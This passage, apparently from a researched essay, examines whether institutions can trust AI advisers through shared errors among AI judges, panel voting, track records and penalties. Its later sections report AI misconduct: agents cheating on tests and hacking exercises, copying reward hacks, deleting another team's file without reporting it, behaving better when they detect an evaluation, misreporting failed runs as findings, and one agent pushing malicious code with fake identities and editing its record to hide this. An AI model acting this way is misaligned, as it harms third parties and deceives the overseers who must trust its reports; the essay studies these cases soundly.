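Shared mistakes matter even more when one AI system checks another. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark, without an answer key, 39 models' answers to questions from a hard general-knowledge test. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. The correlation between similarity and marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after adjusting for each model's accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a larger Llama model 67% of the time, even though the small Qwen model scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model scored 51%.

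This can happen without anything like loyalty, because a judge that would give a wrong answer itself will mark that answer correct when another model gives it. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrated models less accurate than themselves for this reason. The judges also underrated more accurate models, because a judge cannot credit a right answer to a question it gets wrong itself. A regulator that used one company's model to check another's could therefore miss the errors the two models share.

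### When advisers agree because they are right

Two accurate advisers should agree often. If each is right 95% of the time on yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, they will agree on 90.5% of questions. If each is right only 60% of the time, they will agree on 52%. A rise in agreement between newer models may therefore mean only that they have become more accurate.

Goel and colleagues corrected for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If they actually do so on 91%, which is halfway from 82% to 100%, the simplest version of the corrected score is 0.5. The version Goel and colleagues used also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes into account the probability each model assigned to each option.

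Any correction requires an assumption about how much agreement to expect. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that the conclusion depends on this assumption, because some questions are hard for everyone and nobody can define "hard" without reference to a particular set of models. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, using the smaller models' mistakes as the measure, and the correlation among the stronger models hardly changed. The assumption also matters less to an official than to a researcher, because an official whose advisers are both wrong about a difficult claim is misled just as badly as if they had copied each other.

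The answer key may also be wrong. On 134 of the 1,500 questions about images in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), every model that gave a usable answer chose the same option, which the key marked as wrong. Some of those may be errors in the key, which would make the models' agreement a sign of accuracy. But *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) reports a manual check of three disputed questions from another test, and there was independent evidence that the key was wrong for only one of them. Another was ambiguous, and the third listed the same wrong option twice.

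Models also agree when there is no correct answer. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) found that in a task where players simply had to pick an option, pairs of different language models made the same choice 37% of the time and pairs of people 14% of the time, a gap that accuracy can't explain.

The best evidence for trusting agreement comes from mathematics. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had four models from different developers solve problems separately. Their errors had a correlation of 0.47, so by the formula they count as only 1.7 independent models. Yet all four gave the same answer on 85% of 500 competition problems, and 99.5% of those unanimous answers were right.

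The formula counts two models as erring together whenever both are wrong, even if they give different wrong answers. On a mathematics problem with thousands of possible answers, models that are wrong usually give different answers, so agreement is a strong sign that they are right. If two advisers make independent errors and are each right 80% of the time, then when they agree on a yes-or-no question, they are right with probability 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or 94%. If there are ten equally likely wrong answers, the chance that they agree on a wrong one falls from 0.04 to 0.004, and they are right 99.4% of the time when they agree. An institution could therefore ask its advisers for a quantity, such as the dose at which a solvent doubles the risk of cancer, before asking whether the solvent is dangerous.

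Agreement between AI advisers doesn't help if they all tend toward the same wrong answer. Liu found cases in graduate-level science where all the models applied the same convention, such as reporting a result in the usual textbook unit when the question called for another.

### What panels add

An institution can skip much of this theory by measuring how often a unanimous panel is wrong on the kinds of questions it asks. The results below come from Liu; *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026); and *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026).

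| Panel | Task | Unanimous answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Four models from different developers | Competition mathematics | 0.5% |
| Nine models from seven developers | Whether one sentence follows from another | 9.1% |
| One small model, asked eight times | Medical examination questions | 13.4% |
| Four models from different developers | Graduate-level science | 23.1% |
| Four models from different developers | Ten-option general knowledge | 29.8% |

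Agreement was still informative in the worst of these cases. Liu's panel was right on 70% of the general-knowledge questions it answered unanimously, compared with only 46% overall.

Asking one model repeatedly is the weakest form of corroboration. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed tests in which GPT-4.1 answered each graduate-level science question 50 times. When at least 80% of its answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) found that 60% of models' wrong answers to financial questions stayed the same when the wording or presentation changed.

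Kohli's nine models were worth 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, that would have happened on fewer than one. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, and on two similar tests the best member beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence. But even on items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.7 independent models.

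Majority voting did no better on legal questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often missed the right answer because models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. An institution that can test advisers on questions it already knows the answers to may do better to find the best one than to poll them all. Without such questions, it can't tell which adviser is best, and a vote at least protects it from picking the worst.

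In the debate experiment by Carro and colleagues, most of the gain in accuracy came from the debate itself rather than from combining people's votes. Small groups' majority votes were right 43.1% of the time before a debate and 62.5% after it, but individuals were also right 61.3% of the time after it. Counting votes therefore added about one point, and giving more weight to confident people added about three more. Three independent judges who were each right 61.3% of the time would be right about 67% of the time by majority vote, but the experiment was too small to show whether people fell short of that.

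Carro and colleagues found no significant gain from voting among AI judges, or from using seven instead of three. That is weak evidence against AI panels, because the researchers had instructed about half the judges to hold a false belief, and the votes largely followed the instructions. When the judges held discussions in panels of seven copies of one model, those in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed models from several companies, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The judges in the mixed panels also had different invented personalities, so the mix of models may not explain all of the improvement.

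### What might make advisers more independent

Different training data is the obvious remedy for shared errors, but whether two models come from different companies is a poor guide to whether their training data differs. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between strong models from different companies and 0.40 between three of Google's. The correlation fell to 0.07 when a strong model was paired with a small one. However, adding weaker models to make a panel more independent does not always make it more accurate. Adding five small models to six strong ones doubled the panel's effective number of independent models, from 1.9 to 3.8, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, while GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on their own reached 93.3%. On a second set of questions, about safety, the mixed panel did better, scoring 71.3% against 68.0%.

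An office might be able to choose advisers that differ from one another even if it doesn't know any right answers. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compressed texts written by 38 models, much as a computer compresses files. Two texts with similar patterns take up less space when compressed together. The pairs of models whose writing differed most by this measure had about half as many shared errors beyond chance as the most similar pairs. The relationship was fairly weak once the researchers allowed for accuracy and similarity of meaning, so the method might narrow a list of candidates but could not replace a test.

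An adviser given different evidence resembles Goldman's expert who looks for new objections. When a model gave the same answer to a question all eight times, Wang and colleagues searched the medical literature for evidence against that answer and asked again. The model changed 14% to 26.5% of its wrong answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of its right ones. In their main test, 100 of 746 unanimous answers were wrong. At the middle of those ranges, the model would change about 20 of the 100 wrong answers and 28 of the 646 right ones. A changed answer is therefore a good reason to send the question to a doctor, but not to adopt the new answer.

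Human advisers probably share fewer errors with one another than AI advisers do. Kohli estimated that ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones. But he drew their answers at random from a pool instead of following individuals, and he used the same pool to define the right answer, so a mistake that most people make would have counted as correct. A human expert also adds less if she consulted the same model first.

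Physical measurement should do the most to reduce shared errors, because a laboratory instrument did not learn from the same text as a language model. If an AI adviser concludes from old records that a well is contaminated, and a laboratory then finds solvent in a sample from the well, the two are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason. This is Goldman's case of independent experiments. None of these studies of language models tested it, so the argument for it rests on how instruments work. Many of the claims that institutions most need to corroborate, such as what a foreign leader intends to do, also cannot be checked by physical measurement.

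## Do track records and penalties work on AI advisers?

Institutions trust human experts partly because of their past results and partly because experts who lie could lose their careers or their freedom. An AI adviser can build a track record too, but the argument for deferring to one that is right 95% of the time assumes that someone has measured that rate and that it will hold for the next case. Penalties are harder to apply to an AI adviser, because it has no career and can't go to prison.

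### How many cases a record needs

As a rule of thumb, after *n* cases without a failure, an adviser's error rate could still be as high as 3/*n*. That is about 1% after 300 cases, and about 1 in 1,000 after 3,000 trials of an AI model. If the adviser fails once, it takes about 470 cases to support the same 1% limit.

An expert who testifies in 20 trials a year would need 15 years to reach 300 cases, even if she could learn each time whether she had been right. An AI adviser can work through 300 closed cases in an afternoon. But if an agency is choosing between two good advisers, one wrong 5% of the time and the other 3%, it needs about 1,500 answers from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

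Bank regulators have been scoring models they did not build since the 1990s. Each day, a large bank's risk model estimates a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1 day in 100. Under rules that the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, issued in 1996, supervisors count how many times the bank's losses exceeded the estimate over 250 trading days. An accurate model should have two or three of these misses. The bank passes with four or fewer. At five, it normally has to hold more capital, and at ten, the supervisor presumes that the model is faulty.

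| How often the model really misses | Chance of passing (four misses or fewer) |
|---|---|
| 1% of days, as stated | 89% |
| 2% | 44% |
| 3% | 13% |

An accurate model fails about 11% of the time, and a model that errs at twice the stated rate passes about 44% of the time. Lowering the limit to three misses would reduce the less accurate model's pass rate to 26%, but it would raise the accurate model's failure rate to 24%.

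Collecting more cases solves this problem. With 2,500 days and a limit of 34 misses, an accurate model would fail about 3% of the time, and one with twice the error rate would pass about 1% of the time. A bank needs ten years to trade for 2,500 days, and by then it will have changed both its business and its model. An agency with 2,500 closed cases could test an AI adviser on all of them within days. Banks do have the advantage of learning their actual losses every evening.

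### From test scores to real work

In 2007 and 2008, after years of hardly any misses, several large banks had losses that exceeded their models' estimates on far more days than the rules allowed. The models had been fitted to data from calm markets. A track record is evidence about cases similar to those it covers, so someone has to judge whether the next case is similar.

Most published records of AI models are scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many of these scores into one index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly level on that index in November 2026. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, compared them on tasks from Epoch's own work, and people graded the models' work by hand. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. None of the six models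 tested met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task.

An October round of the same exercise suggests why a benchmark can mislead. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to mark, and that developers sometimes train models for the benchmarks. The models did worse on open-ended work. When GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models, it set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not produce an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A decision-maker who read only its conclusions could easily have believed them.

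In October the two companies' previous models had tied at 65%, so their records showed no sign of the gap that Hong found a month later. Old records can also understate what AI can now do. The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on real freelance projects. When it began, the best system matched a paid professional on 2.5% of them. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5.

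Which model comes first depends on the work. Lee's finding is also the paper's title, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as law, finance and chip design, which reverses Epoch's order. Epoch's tasks are few and reflect what one organisation wants, so a drug agency should not simply adopt its ranking either. The agency would do better to grade advisers on its own past work. Epoch did this with the narrow task of drawing basic charts, and now partly automates it because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt.

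A company's reputation is an even rougher guide. In December 2026 the security firm Gray Swan began publishing how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives rates of 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which Google released six days apart. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for a third Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report it. The test repeats each variant of its 25 scenarios five times, but a buyer learns less from five attempts at one scenario than from five different scenarios.

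Cheating can also inflate a track record. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited 22 models on 23 hacking exercises. The models passed 41.5% of the exercises on average, but solved only 26.1% without cheating. In the other passes they cheated, for example by looking up a published solution. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that models cheated in every capability test it had run. An institution that scores an adviser on old cases therefore has to make sure the adviser can't find the outcomes online.

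### Sources that behave differently under test

Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that could recognise an emissions test. In the laboratory, a car runs on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds while its steering wheel stays still. The software switched the pollution controls fully on when it detected these conditions and turned them down on the road. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University reported that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides when they drove it on ordinary roads with portable instruments attached. The company admitted the deception in 2015.

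The cars had an excellent record in official tests, and a thousand more laboratory tests would only have added more good results. The 3/*n* rule is valid only if a source behaves the same way in the cases that matter as it did in the test.

AI models can recognise tests too. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) leaves GPT-6 Astra out of some of AISI's comparisons because it recognised the simulations too often for the results to be informative. Newer Claude models misbehaved less than older ones in the same scenarios, but they also noted more often in their reasoning that they might be under evaluation, and models that noticed this generally refrained from misbehaving. AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used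 Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that behaved differently during tests, whereas a model may learn to do this in training without anyone intending it. An inspector may therefore find no engineer to blame. A model can also mistake a real situation for a test and do something it would otherwise avoid.

Researchers caught Volkswagen by testing its cars on the road, and an institution could similarly test an adviser by mixing closed cases into its daily work. If five of the 100 claims an office handles each day are old ones with known outcomes, it will have 300 scores after 60 working days. The old claims must look current, including their dates and forms. The developer could also replace the model during those 12 weeks.

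### What lying costs a human expert

A witness who knowingly lies in an American federal court can go to prison for up to five years. Prosecutors rarely charge experts with perjury, though, because they would have to prove that the expert did not believe her own opinion. Professional bodies can punish bad testimony without proving a lie, but their decisions don't always stand. In 2005 the General Medical Council struck off Roy Meadow, the paediatrician who had squared the odds at Sally Clark's trial. The High Court reversed the decision a year later because he had made his mistake in good faith.

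Penalties can deter lying even when punishment is rare. Suppose an expert would gain *g* by lying and lose *L* if exposed, and the chance of exposure is *d*. She can expect to gain from lying only if *g* is greater than *dL*. An expert who could gain $10,000 and would lose a career worth $2 million has a reason to be honest as long as the chance of exposure is above 0.5%. Someone other than the judge can expose her, so penalties can deter lies about claims that nobody in the courtroom can verify. They deter much less when nobody will ever be able to verify the claim, such as what caused one marine's cancer, because *d* is then close to zero.

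### What can reach an AI adviser

An AI adviser has nothing to lose that corresponds to *L*. Kouremetis tried threatening models anyway. Stricter instructions, which listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. The warning may have had little to do with the drop, since the same instructions also made clearer what counted as cheating. Eight models still passed by cheating, and cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test's own computer systems. Four models cheated more under some of the instructions than without them, though with only 23 exercises each this could be chance.

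Courts and professions also punish one offender to discourage others, but this can fail badly among AI agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see their teammates' work. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents also copied a cheat labelled "rejected", and 34% cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. The penalty was mild, since the teammate lost only that one submission, but the rejected cheat still showed other agents how to cheat, and many copied it.

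A developer can retrain a model, which changes its behavior without relying on fear of punishment. Retraining also changes every copy of the model, whereas striking off one doctor doesn't change the others. However, the developer can penalize only the lies it catches. If a model tells 100 lies in training and the developer catches 60, the model learns to avoid those 60, but training may reward the other 40 as if they were true. The model could become more honest, or better at telling lies the developer doesn't catch.

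Developers seem able to reduce misconduct when they try. Faisal reports that OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest cheating rates in Gray Swan's test. *GPT-6 Astra* describes a new test that OpenAI based on a July 2026 incident in which a group of its agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Such a test is most useful against a repeat of that incident.

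A developer can also withdraw a model, or a regulator can force it to. Withdrawal costs the developer sales and protects users from the model's faults, but the replacement starts without a track record.

Only people or companies can pay fines and damages. So far, the payers have mostly been those who relied on an AI system or offered it to the public. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 because they had submitted court decisions made up by ChatGPT and then stood by them. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and the reply was yes. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a customer about 800 Canadian dollars because a chatbot on its website had given him wrong information about refunds. The airline had argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions.

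Holding users liable gives them a reason to check the advice, which helps when they can check it, as they can with a cited court decision. If they can't, they can only stop using the adviser or take the risk. The developer can do more to reduce errors but is harder to sue. In 2025 a judge in Georgia ruled for OpenAI against a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of embezzlement, noting that OpenAI warned users about mistakes and that the journalist who received the answer had not believed it. The European Union's revised product liability law, due to apply from December 2026, covers software. It compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for a benefit that an office wrongly refused on an AI adviser's recommendation.

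Another approach is to adapt the bank rules, which require a bank with too many misses to hold more capital whether or not anyone lied. A government could similarly contract to pay an AI developer less as errors in a blind sample rose. Nobody would have to establish what the model intended, which is hard to do even for people in perjury cases. The contract would need an independent scorer and enough cases to keep much of the fee from depending on chance.

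A developer is also more exposed to penalties than a single witness. Suppose each false statement has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being discovered. A witness who makes ten has a 99% chance that none will be discovered. If a model makes 10,000 across thousands of offices, at least one will almost certainly be discovered, and its developer may then have to answer for all the others. But that can happen only if someone connects the discovered error with the rest, which separate offices may not do unless they report errors to a common body.

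### Deception in a hacking test

In July 2026 AISI gave several models a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with access to the real internet and the developers' filters against hacking switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 10 of the 122 runs in which agents acted against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

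AISI had neither told the agent to deceive anyone nor forbidden it to. In some runs, an error in the instructions also made the exercise seem impossible to solve as intended. Anthropic still called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reported.

Mythos 5 had referred to the people it targeted as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether this explained its behaviour. They went back to the point just before it submitted the code, added up to 16 pieces of evidence to the summary it was working from that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and let it continue in a simulation. Separately, they asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

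After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. With all 16 edits in place, it still attacked every time. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also often attacked when they said that doing so would cause harm. Everything in this follow-up was simulated, so a model that suspected this was right. Even so, a model's answer about what would be wrong was a poor guide to what it did.

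Mythos 5 was carrying out a long task without its usual safeguards, so the incident doesn't show how often an AI adviser would lie about a benefit claim. It does suggest that when an official suspects an adviser of taking an improper shortcut, asking it is not enough, and she also needs a log of its actions that it cannot edit.

### Whether AI is easier to hold to account

The same investigations support a more hopeful view. AISI repeatedly returned Mythos 5 to the moment before it lied, changed one fact and checked whether it lied again, which no court can do with a witness. AISI could also run the same scenarios on rival models. If an AI adviser recommended refusing a Camp Lejeune claim, an investigator with access to the same version could change the claimant's sex from male to female, keep everything else the same and ask a thousand times. The results would be better evidence of bias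 than anything a lawyer could learn by questioning a human expert.

Investigators can also search everything a model has written. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search for cases in which Anthropic's models had gained access to other people's systems. The first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed a fourth, which came to light after staff preparing material for METR noticed more relevant transcripts. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million of these, and Claude reviewed them and found nothing else as serious. Nobody could search a human expert's career like this. But a Claude model was judging other Claude models, and AI judges tend to miss the mistakes they would make themselves.

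Rerunning a model a thousand times can show that its answers are consistent, or that a claimant's sex changes its recommendation, but no number of reruns can show that a consistent answer is true. To rerun the model, an investigator needs the original version, the complete instructions and the documents it was given. An official who consults the model over the internet may have only her own side of the exchange, and the developer decides how long to keep the rest.
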